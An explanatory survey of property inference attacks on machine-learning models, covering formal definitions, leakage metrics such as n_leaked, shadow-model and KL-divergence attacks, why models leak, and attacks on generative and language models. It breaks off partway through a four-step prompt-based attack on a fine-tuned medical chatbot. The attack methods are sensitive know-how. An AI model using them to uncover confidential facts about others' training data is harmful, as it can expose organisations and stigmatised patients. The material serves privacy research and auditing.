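# Property inference attacks: how properties of a training set leak, are amplified by untrusted parties, and can be protected

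## What property inference is and how its success is measured

Property inference means learning a fact about a machine-learning model's training set as a whole by examining the trained model. The fact may be a proportion, such as the share of women in a set of medical records, or whether the set contains something, such as any photograph of a given person. Many researchers call this "distribution inference" instead, because the attacker usually learns a feature of the population the training examples came from. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, credit Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues with identifying the threat, in attacks that recovered the accent of the speakers in a speech-recognition system's training data.

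Suppose a company wants to build a smile detector but has only 10,000 photographs of its customers, too few to train a good image model from scratch. It downloads a large model that another organisation has trained, keeps most of the layers unchanged and trains only the last ones on its own photographs. This is called transfer learning. The downloaded model is the upstream model, and the finished smile detector is the downstream model. The company keeps the photographs private but puts the detector online, where anyone can submit a picture and receive a score for how likely the face is to be smiling.

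An outsider who never sees the training photographs may still want to know whether most of the customers are women, whether any are elderly, or whether one particular man is among them. The company did not intend the smile detector to answer any of these questions. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2023) studied such detectors in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, with 10,000 photographs in each downstream training set.

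To state the question exactly, let f be a function that takes one training example and returns 1 if the example has the target property and 0 if it does not. If the training set holds n examples x₁, …, xₙ, the share with the property is

t = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

With 8,000 women among the 10,000 photographs, t is 0.8. The property need not be recorded explicitly in the data. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) targeted, among other properties, the share of emails with a negative tone in a spam filter's training data, which had no column for tone. Text can also reveal a property indirectly. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) point out that a patient who mentions "my gynecologist" has indicated her gender without stating it. Suri and Evans's definition also covers sensitive facts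 that are not shares, such as the average number of links per node in a network.

### The distinguishing game

In the usual formal definition, the attacker has to decide which of two candidate populations the training data came from, which is easier than estimating t. Suri and Evans define this as a game between a trainer and an adversary, a format that cryptographers use to define security. Both players know a public distribution D, here faces with smile labels, and two functions, G₀ and G₁, that transform it. In this example, G₀ yields a population in which half the faces belong to women, and G₁ yields one in which a fifth do. The game runs as follows.

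1. The trainer flips a fair coin and records the result as a secret bit b, either 0 or 1.
2. The trainer draws a training set S from G₀(D) if b is 0, or from G₁(D) if b is 1.
3. The trainer trains a model M on S.
4. The trainer gives the adversary access to M.
5. The adversary runs a procedure of her own choosing on M and announces a guess, b′.

Her advantage is the difference that the secret bit makes to her guess:

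Adv = | Pr(b′ = 1 when b = 1) − Pr(b′ = 1 when b = 0) |

The advantage ranges from 0, for an adversary who ignores the model, to 1, for one who always guesses right. The formula takes the absolute value because an adversary who is always wrong can reverse her answers. When the coin is fair and the adversary beats chance, her advantage is twice her accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 89.6% gives an advantage of 0.79. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that recasts five kinds of privacy attack as games, explains why a raw success rate is not enough. If an attribute can take only one value, an attacker will "infer" it every time and learn nothing, so a fair measure has to subtract the success she could have had without the model.

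In this version the adversary takes no part in steps 1 to 3. In other versions she can supply some of the training data, and in the version by Tian and colleagues she can supply the upstream model.

The game also simplifies real attacks in ways that favour the adversary. She only has to decide whether the share of women is, say, 50% or 20%, but a real attacker can rarely narrow it to two exact values. Suri and Evans list this among the limits of their definition, and they also test attacks that estimate the share directly. The adversary also knows the distribution D. In experiments, researchers simulate this by splitting a dataset in two and giving one part to the victim and the other to the attacker. This assumes that a real attacker can find data much like the victim's.

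If the first candidate share is zero and the second is anything above zero, the adversary is testing whether the training set contains any example with the property. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) calls this case "property existence". The two shares can be much closer together than a half and a fifth, since ten photographs of one man among 10,000 make a share of only 0.1%.

### Three attacks on the same detector

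The names of privacy attacks are easy to confuse. Suri and Evans complain that some papers have used "attribute inference" for what they call distribution inference. The smile detector example helps to tell the attacks apart.

In membership inference, the attacker has a photograph and wants to know whether the company trained on it. In attribute inference, she knows part of one training record and wants the rest. For example, she might have a training photograph with the lower half of the face cropped off and try to recover whether the company had labelled it as smiling. Both attacks concern a single record, whereas property inference concerns the training set as a whole, such as what share of the faces belong to women. The attacker starts with no training records, and the photographs of women she needs for the attack can come from anywhere. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) makes the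 same distinction between the privacy of a sample and the privacy of a dataset, and notes that removing names from medical records does nothing to hide the proportion of patients with each diagnosis.

The distinction matters for defence because differential privacy, the standard guarantee for individual records, limits only how much any one record can change the model. It does little to hide the proportion of training records that have a given property, since that proportion depends on thousands of records together.

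Chaudhari and colleagues describe the existence test both as a special case of property inference and as a generalisation of membership inference. Suppose the property is "shows this particular man". The attacker does not have the company's pictures of him and may not know whether any exist, but she can learn roughly what they would look like by collecting others from his social media pages. Salem and colleagues formalise this case as a choice between two training distributions, one with the man's data in the mixture and one without. This is formally property inference, even though the attacker learns that a specific person is in the set. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, likewise place attacks on one user's whole contribution between membership inference, which is finer, and property inference, which is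 coarser.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has all the model's parameters, as does anyone who receives a model that runs on their own phone. With black-box access, she can submit pictures and read the output scores, such as 0.93 for "smiling". With label-only access, she sees only the predicted label, "smiling" or "not smiling". Salem and colleagues mention that some spam filters and auto-completion systems work this way. Usage varies between papers. Chase and colleagues, for example, reserve "black box" for label-only access, so their attacks need less access than the term usually implies.

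The attacker's background knowledge also matters. Huang and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who can only query the model and a "grey-box" attacker who also knows the pretrained model, the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the training set, and has similar data of her own.

An attacker who has similar data can practise on models she trains herself. From her own photographs she assembles many training sets in which half the faces are women's and many in which a fifth are, and she trains a smile detector on each set. These detectors are called shadow models, and she knows the share of women in the training set of each one. She uses them to train a meta-classifier, which takes a model as input (its parameters, or its scores on a fixed list of pictures) and predicts which share its training set had. She then applies the meta-classifier to the company's detector. Training this many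 models takes a lot of computation. In the experiments of Suri and Evans, the simulated attacker trained 800 shadow models for each candidate share.

### Accuracy, AUC and n_leaked

Most attacks compute a score for the victim's model and declare the property present if the score exceeds a threshold, so their accuracy depends on the threshold. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen model whose training set has the property scores higher than a randomly chosen model whose training set lacks it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Tian and colleagues tried to detect whether the training sets of smile detectors included photographs of a particular person. When the detectors used an ordinary upstream model, the AUC was 0.50, whether the training set of 10,000 contained ten such photographs or a hundred. With an upstream model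 that they had trained for this attack, it was 1.0 in both cases.

Accuracy and AUC are both averages. Salem and colleagues cite the argument that an attacker who is reliably right in a few cases has succeeded even if her average is poor. By this argument, evaluators should also report how many true cases an attack identifies when it produces almost no false positives.

Neither number accounts for how hard the task was. An attack could score 95% at telling a training set that is half women from one that is all women, which should be easy, or at telling 50% from 52%, which should be much harder. Suri and Evans therefore propose n_leaked, the number of records that someone without access to the model would need to draw from the training distribution to do as well as the attacker.

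Their answer starts from a ceiling. Let α₀ and α₁ be the two candidate shares, and compute two ratios: the smaller share divided by the larger, and the smaller of the two remainders (1 − α₀ and 1 − α₁) divided by the larger. Call whichever ratio is greater r. Suri and Evans prove that no test on n records can exceed an accuracy of

½ + ½ √(1 − rⁿ)

Setting this equal to the accuracy ω that an attack achieved, and solving for n, gives

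n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log r

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports a black-box attack on smile detectors that distinguished a share of women of 0.5 from a share of 0.2 with 89.6% accuracy. The two ratios are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so r is the larger, 0.625. The numerator is the logarithm of 4 × 0.896 × 0.104 = 0.373, which is −0.987, and the logarithm of r is −0.470. Dividing the first by the second gives an n_leaked of 2.1, so by this measure the detector revealed about as much as two photographs would. For an accuracy of 95%, Suri and Evans calculate that n_leaked is about 3 when the shares are 0.5 and 1.0, and about 42 when they are 0.5 and 0.52.

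n_leaked is only a lower bound on the number of records needed to match an attack's accuracy, because its formula comes from an upper bound on accuracy that is often far out of reach. Someone who draws two photographs and counts the women can tell a 50% share of women from a 20% share with at most 69.5% accuracy. By the binomial distribution, reaching 89.6% takes sixteen photographs. The bound is much looser when the shares are close together. Telling 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy takes close to 6,800 records, but the formula gives 42.

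The measure has a second version for attacks that estimate the share outright. If the true share is α and the attack's average squared error is ω, then

n_leaked = α(1 − α) / ω

This version involves no ceiling, because the expected squared error from counting n random records is exactly α(1 − α)/n. An attack that is typically off by five percentage points when the true share is 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0025, the same as counting 100 random records. The two versions can give very different values for the same leak. On a set of hand X-rays, Suri and Evans report a median n_leaked of 6.2 for attacks that chose between two shares of female patients, and about 269 for attacks that estimated the share. When they used the estimating attack to choose between two shares, the figure rose only from 6.2 to 15, which suggests that most of the difference comes from the formulas rather than the attacks.

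### The dispute over harm

It is less clear whether property inference harms anyone than how to measure it. Suri and Evans point out that a statistical model is supposed to capture the statistics of its training distribution, so it is hard to say where intended learning ends and an attack begins. Their game does not distinguish between the two. An adversary scores the same for detecting that many of the training faces are smiling, which a smile detector might be expected to reflect, as for detecting that most are female.

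Huang and colleagues suggest separating the properties a model should hide from those it may reveal according to the model's purpose. No useful model can hide every property of its training data, but they argue that owners usually want to protect only a few, which tend to have little to do with the model's task. A customer-service chatbot, for example, doesn't need to reflect its customers' incomes. This distinction works well for the smile detector but less well when the confidential property is related to the task. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, imagines a hospital that trains a model to predict sepsis, and an insurer who queries it to learn whether the patients came mainly from intensive care or from the emergency department. Intensive-care patients are older and develop sepsis more often, so it is hard to separate where the patients came from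 from what the model needs to learn.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, objects on different grounds. He accepts that property inference is possible but denies that it poses much risk to the people in the data. He argues that the attacker learns something general about the training set and nothing specific about any one person, so disclosure may embarrass the developer but can hardly expose an individual. His examples, taken from well-known papers in the field, are whether a classifier's training data included Google traffic, whether its training images were noisy, and whether an image generator learned mainly from pictures of white men.

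Domingo-Ferrer allows one exception, for federated learning, in which many devices jointly train a model without pooling their data. If one of those devices is a phone that holds its owner's health measurements, a property of the phone's data is a property of the owner. The argument matters in practice because, he thinks, European regulation treats releasing a model as nearly as dangerous as releasing the data, which pushes developers towards defences that can lower accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

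Much of the reply to Domingo-Ferrer concerns organisations rather than individuals. Chase and colleagues describe a company that shares a spam filter trained on internal email. If the filter reveals that the tone of the emails turned negative near the end of a financial quarter, outsiders may conclude that results will be poor. A financial firm might likewise want to share a fraud detector without revealing the volume of its transactions. Chaudhari and colleagues add that a competitor could learn the demographics of a rival's clients and adjust its advertising. These harms are plausible, but they are breaches of confidentiality and do not refute Domingo-Ferrer's claim about individuals. An example from Huang and colleagues comes closer to individual harm. A hospital may want to conceal that many of its patients have HIV, because the knowledge could bring stigma, some of which could fall on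 patients whom nobody has identified.

Properties shared by almost none or almost all of the records pose a more direct problem for Domingo-Ferrer's view. If nearly every record in a training set belongs to someone with a certain disease, an attacker who learns this and already knows that a neighbour is in the set can infer the neighbour's diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer accepts essentially the same point about membership inference, that presence in a set of patients who all share a disease discloses the disease.

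Domingo-Ferrer's argument fits worst when the property is the presence of a named person. Tian and colleagues give the example of a training set that the attacker knows to consist of patients with a particular disease, so that finding a person in it reveals their illness. Domingo-Ferrer argues that a person can plausibly deny membership, because a record that matches their age, job and postcode may belong to somebody else who shares them. That defence is much weaker for photographs, because few people share a face. In practice, people are protected because the attack fails against ordinary models, at least in the smile-detector experiments, where the AUC was no better than chance until the researchers tampered with the upstream model.

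Even when a test is strong, most of its positive results can be wrong if the attacker has no prior reason for suspicion. The game's fair coin makes presence and absence equally likely, but a real attacker may face very different odds. Suppose a test catches 95% of the training sets that contain the man and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not. If an attacker searches many models for his face and only one training set in a thousand contains him, there will be about fifty false alarms for every correct one, so a positive result will be right about 2% of the time. If the attacker already has even odds that the man attended a particular clinic, a positive result will be right 95% of the time.

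Before presenting their own, stronger attack, Suri, Lu and colleagues wrote that the best existing attacks generally leaked no more information than one or two records would reveal, and that this seemed unlikely to pose a serious privacy risk in most cases. These low counts are weaker evidence for that judgement than they appear, because n_leaked is only a lower bound. The chance-level AUC for a named person is better evidence, but for a narrower question.

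People with no hostile purpose can also use the same test. Domingo-Ferrer considers auditing for bias a more relevant use of property inference than attack. Tian and colleagues mention a model trained on records of all of an organisation's employees. If older people were absent from those records, that would be evidence that the organisation employs too few of them. Naidu's example is checking whether a deployed model's training data were balanced by gender or mostly male. An auditor who doubts a vendor's claim that half the training faces belong to women can take the claim as G₀ and the suspected imbalance as G₁, then run the same test as an adversary would.

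## Reading a property from an ordinarily trained classifier

An attacker who takes no part in training has only the finished model to work from. The standard method comes from *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013), which was concerned with trade secrets rather than privacy. If two speech recognisers use the same published algorithm and one works better, the difference probably lies in the training data, which a competitor would like to know about. The researchers could not get legal permission to attack a commercial product, so they attacked the same kinds of algorithm in open-source software. They assumed that the attacker has the complete model and knows which algorithm produced it. She uses that algorithm to train shadow models, about half of them on data with the target property. She turns each shadow model into one or more lists of numbers,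 called feature vectors, and labels each vector according to whether that model's training set had the property. She then trains a meta-classifier on the labelled vectors, as in the smile-detector example. Finally, she turns the victim's model into vectors in the same way and runs the meta-classifier on those.

In the speech experiment, the property was that every speaker in the training set had an Indian English accent. The recogniser was a hidden Markov model, which describes each phoneme (basic speech sound) by probability distributions over audio measurements. Each feature vector held the 25 means and 25 variances for one phoneme. The meta-classifier, a decision tree, recognised 91% of the vectors from Indian-accent models (recall), but only three quarters of the vectors it labelled "Indian" came from such models (precision). When Ateniese and colleagues kept only the five phonemes that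 differed most between accents, precision and recall both rose to 95% or more, and the tree shrank from over 800 nodes to 21.

Their other target was a support vector machine that separated two kinds of internet traffic, web browsing and address look-ups. They trained 70 of these, half on web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half on web traffic that never did. A support vector machine stores some of its training examples, called support vectors, and the meta-classifier took these as input. It picked out the Google vectors with 95% precision and 93% recall. The attack therefore consisted largely of recognising Google traffic in training examples that were openly stored in the model.

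Both experiments also used all-or-nothing training sets. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers trained on such biased data would probably perform badly and that companies would be unlikely to sell them.

### Why the order of neurons matters

The method did not transfer well to neural networks. The obvious feature vector for a network is a list of all its weights, but the same network can produce a huge number of different lists. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which neuron j computes

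hⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

from the input x, and the network outputs the weighted sum v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c. Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the neuron's own weights and bias, σ is a fixed non-linear function, and vⱼ is the weight that the output gives to the neuron. Exchanging neurons 3 and 7, along with their weights, only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the output stays the same for every input. A layer of 32 neurons has 32! orderings, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. As *Lessons Learned* (2022), a paper on defences, explains, each shadow model trains separately and will most likely end up with its neurons in a different order. A meta-classifier that reads raw weights therefore has to find the same pattern in a different place each time.

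Ganju, Wang and Yang, with two co-authors, dealt with this in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks* (2018) by treating each layer as an unordered set. Their meta-classifier contains a small network φᵢ for each layer i of the target. It applies φᵢ to every neuron in the layer separately and adds up the results:

Lᵢ = φᵢ(neuron 1) + φᵢ(neuron 2) + …

Lᵢ is a sum, so it does not depend on the order of the neurons. For later layers, φᵢ also takes in features computed from the layers before. A final network ρ predicts the property from L₁, L₂ and so on, and the attacker trains ρ and all the φᵢ together on her shadow models. *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018), a master's thesis from the same year, compared this set representation with one that sorts the neurons into a standard order and one that treats the network as a graph,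 and found that the sets revealed the most. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) reports that the permutation-invariant approach raised the lowest accuracy by 30 percentage points over the baseline and the highest by 27.

In one case study, Ganju and colleagues examined a classifier that detects Bitcoin mining from a computer's performance counters. They could infer from it whether its training logs came from machines with patches for Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws. An outsider could use that to find out whether an organisation was still vulnerable.

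Some of the accuracies from this period were too high. Ganju and colleagues reported 97% accuracy at distinguishing census models trained on data that was 38% women from models trained on data that was 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced this figure using the original design. In that design, the attacker's data overlapped with the victim's, and changing the share of women could also change the training set's size and label balance. When they removed these differences, accuracy fell to 62%. They concluded that the meta-classifier had mostly picked up something other than the share of women. They also tested a botnet detector trained on network graphs, where the meta-classifier was almost perfect when attacker and victim drew on the same pool of data but scored about 51% when they did not.

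Suri and Evans also extended the method to convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. The attacker cannot shuffle the weights within a kernel because their positions matter, but the output channels are interchangeable in the same way as neurons. They therefore flattened everything that feeds one output channel into a single row and treated the rows as a set. This worked on networks of up to eight layers, but the gains were modest. When the property was the share of women in a smile detector's training data, reading all the layers gave a median n_leaked (the leak measured in training records) of about 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the convolutional layers alone and 0.05 for the remaining layers.

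### Tests that use only the model's answers

Reading parameters takes more computation as models grow. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives this as a reason to train the meta-classifier on the shadow models' outputs instead, which needs only black-box access. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko built an attack of this kind in 2021, using a fixed list of randomly chosen inputs as queries.

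Suri and Evans showed that an attacker can often manage without a meta-classifier. Their Loss Test needs no shadow models at all. The attacker prepares two labelled test sets, S₀ and S₁, one for each candidate share, and measures the victim's accuracy on both. She guesses

b′ = 1 if acc(M, S₁) > acc(M, S₀), and b′ = 0 otherwise,

on the assumption that a model does best on data like its own training data. The assumption fails when one of the test sets is simply easier. If women's smiles are easier to recognise than men's, for example, every smile detector may do better on the set with more women, whatever its training data.

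The Threshold Test corrects for this with a few shadow models, 50 for each candidate share in their experiments. For each test set S_c, the attacker adds up the accuracies of her two groups of models and takes the difference:

γ_c = Σ acc(M₀ⁱ, S_c) − Σ acc(M₁ⁱ, S_c)

Here M₀ⁱ are the shadow models for the first candidate share and M₁ⁱ those for the second. The attacker keeps the test set that gives the larger absolute gap and finds the accuracy cut-off that best separates the two groups of shadow models. She then guesses the share based on which side of the cut-off the victim's accuracy falls. Both tests work with label-only access, provided the attacker knows the correct labels for her test data. In about 30% of the experiments, the Threshold Test did better than the white-box meta-classifier, which needed 800 shadow models per share.

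An accuracy reduces the model's behaviour on thousands of inputs to one number. The KL divergence attack, which Suri and colleagues introduced in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, uses the individual output scores. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The attacker picks a set X of inputs, half from each candidate distribution, and compares a shadow model N with the victim's model M:

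D(N‖M) = average over x in X of Σ_c N(x)_c · log( N(x)_c / M(x)_c )

N(x)_c is the probability that N gives to class c for input x. For two shadow models, N from the first candidate distribution and P from the second, she computes

λ(M, N, P) = D(N‖M) − D(P‖M)

A positive λ means that the victim's scores are closer to P's. She adds this up over pairs of shadow models and guesses the second distribution if the total is positive:

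b′ = 1 if Σᵢ Σⱼ λ(M, M₀ⁱ, M₁ʲ) > 0

Suppose that for one photograph the victim's detector gives "smiling" a score of 0.70, N gives 0.90 and P gives 0.75. Then D(N‖M) is 0.116 and D(P‖M) is 0.006, so λ is 0.110 and this photograph counts towards the second distribution.

Suri and colleagues attribute the attack's success to its use of pairs, which far outnumber single models. But with n shadow models on each side, the double sum in the formula equals n times the first group's total divergence minus the second's, so it only compares two averages. Pairing can help only through a further step in their implementation, which normalises the differences and counts each pair as a vote. A simpler explanation is that full score distributions contain more information than accuracies, and that comparing them directly is easier than training a meta-classifier to find patterns in thousands of weights. Suri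 and colleagues give the second reason when explaining why their attack usually beat the white-box one.

### How much the classifiers leaked

Suri and colleagues tested the attack in 2022 on twelve combinations of task and property. When the property was a share of records, they compared a training set in which that share was one half with sets in which it ranged from zero to one. The table gives the average n_leaked for eight of the combinations, with the three Texas-100X properties in one row.

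| Dataset and task | Property | KL attack | White-box meta-classifier | Threshold Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, income | share of women | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Census19, income | share of white people | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Texas-100X, surgical procedure | share of women, white or Hispanic patients | 3.7–3.8 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| CelebA photographs, smiling | share of women | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
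| RSNA Bone Age, age from a hand X-ray | share of female patients | 12.1 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv, subject of a paper | average citation links per paper | 182.5 | 11.7 | <0.1 |

By this measure, the KL attack beat the white-box meta-classifier in ten of the twelve cases. Whether Texas-100X, a set of hospital records, looked safe depended heavily on the attack. All the older methods extracted almost nothing from it, and the paper's discussion describes it as having almost no risk, but the KL attack extracted about as much as it did from the census data. The figure for ogbn-arxiv, a network of citations between papers, comes from a separate formula for link counts, so it is not strictly comparable with the rest.

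Individual results also vary widely around these averages. For the share of women in Census19, the mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 5.3, because extreme shares were much easier to detect than moderate ones. Nobody has a good explanation for the differences between datasets. When the X-ray models predicted sex instead of age and the attacker tried to infer the patients' ages, the average rose from 12.1 to 22.6, although the correlation between the two attributes was the same.

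The attack worked even with few shadow models. With five per distribution, the average n_leaked was 3.0 for women in Census19, 2.6 for white people in Census19, 1.1 for women in CelebA and 18.3 for age in the X-ray data. In the same order, the averages were 4.2, 3.3, 3.2 and 22.6 with 50 models, and 6.6, 3.4, 5.1 and 22.8 with 400. Label-only access weakened the attack more in some cases than in others. When Suri and colleagues replaced each label with a score of 0.99 for the predicted class and 0.01 for the other, the average fell from 4.2 to 3.3 for women in Census19 and from 3.2 to 1.4 for women in CelebA.

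Leakage depended more on whether the attacker's shadow models resembled the victim's. Against a two-layer network trained on Census19, an attacker got 4.2 with two-layer networks, 0.9 with random forests, and 0.3 with linear models. For the smile detectors, the average fell from 3.2 to 0.5 when the victim trained a network from scratch and the attacker built on a pretrained one to save effort. In the X-ray experiments, leakage was higher when both sides used the same pretrained model, as they might if both had downloaded a popular one.

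These networks were small by current standards, some with only two layers. There are few newer measurements on classifiers to compare them with, even though Wang and colleagues noted in 2026 that most work on property inference had been on classifiers.

### Why an ordinary model leaks

Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, ask why models leak properties of their training distribution. They start from the function that a perfect model would learn, E[Y|X], which gives the average label Y for each input X. For a smile detector, this is the probability that a given photograph is labelled "smiling". A model can leak for three reasons. This function may differ between the candidate distributions, a wrong assumption built into the model may prevent it from learning the function exactly, or there may be too little data to learn the function exactly. Hartmann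 and colleagues prove with small linear-regression examples that each cause is enough by itself to produce a leak.

One example of a difference in E[Y|X] is a shop that predicts who will buy a surfboard. Sales rise in June in the northern hemisphere and fall in the southern, so a model that has learned the seasons correctly reveals which hemisphere the customers live in. The same can happen with a classifier that detects smiles. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that it gives no clue to whether the person is a man or a woman, and that annotators label 60% of such pictures of women as smiling but only 40% of such pictures of men. The classifier's best score for this photograph, which is the probability that it is labeled as smiling, is 0.50 if half the training faces are women's and 0.44 if a fifth are.

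This kind of leak disappears when the model receives the property as an input. An income model with a column for sex can learn one rule for women and another for men, and neither rule depends on how many women there are. Hartmann and colleagues prove this for the usual experimental design, in which the researcher changes only the share of records with the property. The information the KL attack extracted from Texas-100X, where the inputs include the target attributes, must therefore have come from the models' imperfections.

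To test the effect of a difference in E[Y|X], Hartmann and colleagues generated synthetic data with a random neural network, then made a second version by adding noise to the network's weights. The more noise they added, the more accurately the attacks identified which version a model had trained on. Models that fitted their data better were also easier to attack, which puts privacy in direct conflict with accuracy. The only remedy they propose is to make the model rely on fewer features, preferably ones that cause the label rather than merely correlate with it. Suri and colleagues also found that models with higher task accuracy tended to leak more (correlation above 0.55).

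A wrong assumption leaks in a different way. Suppose the truth is Y = X + 1 plus noise, but the trainer fits a line that has to pass through zero. With plenty of data, the slope settles at

1 + E[X] / E[X²]

If X is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the slope is 1 + 2/5 = 1.4. If every X is twice as large, the slope is 1 + 4/20 = 1.2. The relation between X and Y is the same in both cases, but the slope reveals which inputs the model trained on, and more data will not change that. Choosing a model that suits the data mitigates the leak, and a developer would want to do this anyway. In the matching experiment, Hartmann and colleagues stopped training early to produce badly fitting models, and attacks that estimated a continuous property generally became more accurate as the fit got worse. However, stopping early only approximates the effect of a wrong assumption, because longer training would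 have fixed the poor fit.

A model trained on too little data can leak a property of its training set even when it has the right form. The slope of a fitted line varies between training sets, with a variance of roughly σ²/(n·s²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of records and s² the variance of the inputs. Doubling the standard deviation of the inputs cuts the slope's variance to a quarter, so an unusually high or low slope suggests the narrower input distribution. The effect fades as n grows. Increasing the training set from 512 to 2,048 records reduced the accuracy of attacks that estimated a continuous property, but the white-box attack remained perfectly accurate when it only had to choose between two distributions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend collecting more data only after dealing with the other causes, because a better fit makes a difference in E[Y|X] easier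 to detect.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested the advice about causal features. Four parties each contributed 512 records, and the attacker had to determine whether a particular party had taken part. One input caused the label, and the other was an effect of the label, with a strength that varied between parties. A standard model used both inputs and leaked the most. Much less leaked from a model restricted to the causal input, or from one trained by invariant risk minimisation, a method that searches for features whose relation to the label is the same for every party. Both were less accurate than the standard model on new data from the same parties. Even the causal model leaked a little, which they attribute to the limited amount of data.

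### Where the passive attack fails

Shares that are close together are hard to tell apart. Suri and Evans looked for the smallest difference at which the best of their three attacks was right at least 75% of the time. For the share of women, this difference was 0.5 in both the census and the smile-detector experiments, as large as the gap between a balanced training set and one with no women. It was 0.6 for race in the census data and age in the photographs. The attacks did much better only on the X-ray models, where it was 0.2. Estimating the share directly did not always help. For race in the census data, the average squared error was 0.091, compared with 0.1 for always answering "half". The KL attack improved on these results, but mostly for large differences. *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) adapts the meta-classifier of Ganju and colleagues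 to place the share in one of up to twenty ranges, and describes a trade-off between finer ranges and accuracy.

Rare properties are even harder to infer. To tell whether 0.1% of the records have a property or none do, someone drawing training records at random would need about 2,300 to be right 95% of the time. With twenty records, she would be right 51% of the time. Most of the classifiers above leaked the equivalent of fewer than twenty records, so if they leak no more about rare properties, an attacker should do barely better than chance. This fits the AUC of 0.50 that Tian and colleagues measured when they looked for one person's photographs through an ordinary upstream model. Hartmann and colleagues did detect the presence of a single party, but that party had supplied a quarter of the data.

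A property can leak even when it is unrelated to the task. Suri and colleagues chose four pairs of task and property from the face photographs, with correlations of about 0, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Where the correlation was zero (the task was whether the mouth is open, and the property was the share of people with wavy hair), the KL attack had an average n_leaked below 0.1. For the other pairs it was 3.2, 2.5 and 1.4, so a stronger correlation did not mean a larger leak. But the white-box meta-classifier, which did worse in most other cases, reached 2.4 on wavy hair and could tell a share of 0.5 from one of 0.2 with 92% accuracy. The parameters therefore held information about the share that the KL attack could not find in the scores. Choosing a task unrelated to the secret gives some protection to a developer who publishes only an online service, but a developer who releases the model itself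 cannot rely on it.

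## Reading a property from language models and other generative models

A classifier learns which label goes with which input, so it reveals the make-up of its training data only indirectly. A generative model learns to produce new examples like the ones it trained on, so it has to learn how common each kind of example is. If a fifth of the training faces belong to women, a perfect face generator would produce a woman's face a fifth of the time. An attacker can estimate that share by generating many faces and counting the women.

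Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, were the first to try property inference on GANs. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A GAN they trained on 256 photographs of white women produced almost only images of white women. In the attack, the adversary draws random samples from the generator, labels them with her own classifier, and uses the share of positive labels as her estimate. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for the share of men in a set of celebrity photographs, 2.9 points for an income category in census records, and 9.7 points for the share of young people in another set of faces.

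These errors come from chance and from any bias in the generator or the labelling classifier. Chance gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 samples when the share is one half. Drawing more samples reduces this error but not the bias. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version of the attack for attackers who can choose the generator's random inputs. The attacker trains shadow GANs and searches for a small set of inputs whose outputs best reveal the share. This helped when the attacker could draw only 100 to 125 samples, but plain counting was more accurate with many samples.

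Counting has since worked on diffusion models, which generate an example by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *PriSampler* (2023) reports estimates consistently close to the truth for image models whose training sets were 10% to 50% male. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to models that generate graphs, which are networks such as molecules or social circles. They generated 1,000 graphs from each model and computed averages directly, with no classifier. Across six datasets and three kinds of model, the inferred number of links per node differed from the true value by 0.1% to 13%. Density, the fraction of possible links that exist, was off by 1% to 37%. They did not compare these estimates with guesses based on similar public graphs, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the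 model.

Counting works badly for rare properties. If one man appears in 0.1% of the training photographs, 2,000 samples from a perfect generator would include him about twice, and a real generator may never reproduce his face. In *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for partial resemblance instead, such as similar eyes. Their attacker collects her own images with the property and trains a network that places images of the same person, or the same type of car, close together. She then uses the network to compare the generated images with hers, adds up the highest similarities, and sets a threshold using shadow models. The AUC was above 0.81 for generators trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and above 0.95 for those trained on photographs of cars. For the smile detectors described earlier, the AUC was 0.50 for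 a named person. The data and properties differ, but the gap suggests that generators expose rare properties far more than classifiers do.

### Counting what a language model writes

A language model's output depends on its prompt, so an attacker cannot simply draw random samples. She has to steer the model towards the kind of text it was fine-tuned on without influencing the property she wants to count. In 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced a way to do this and a benchmark called PropInfer. In their example, the model is fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors, and the target property is that the patient is female. The attack has four steps.

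1. The attacker writes a few prompts that fit the setting but do not mention gender, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question."
2. She has the model continue each prompt many times.
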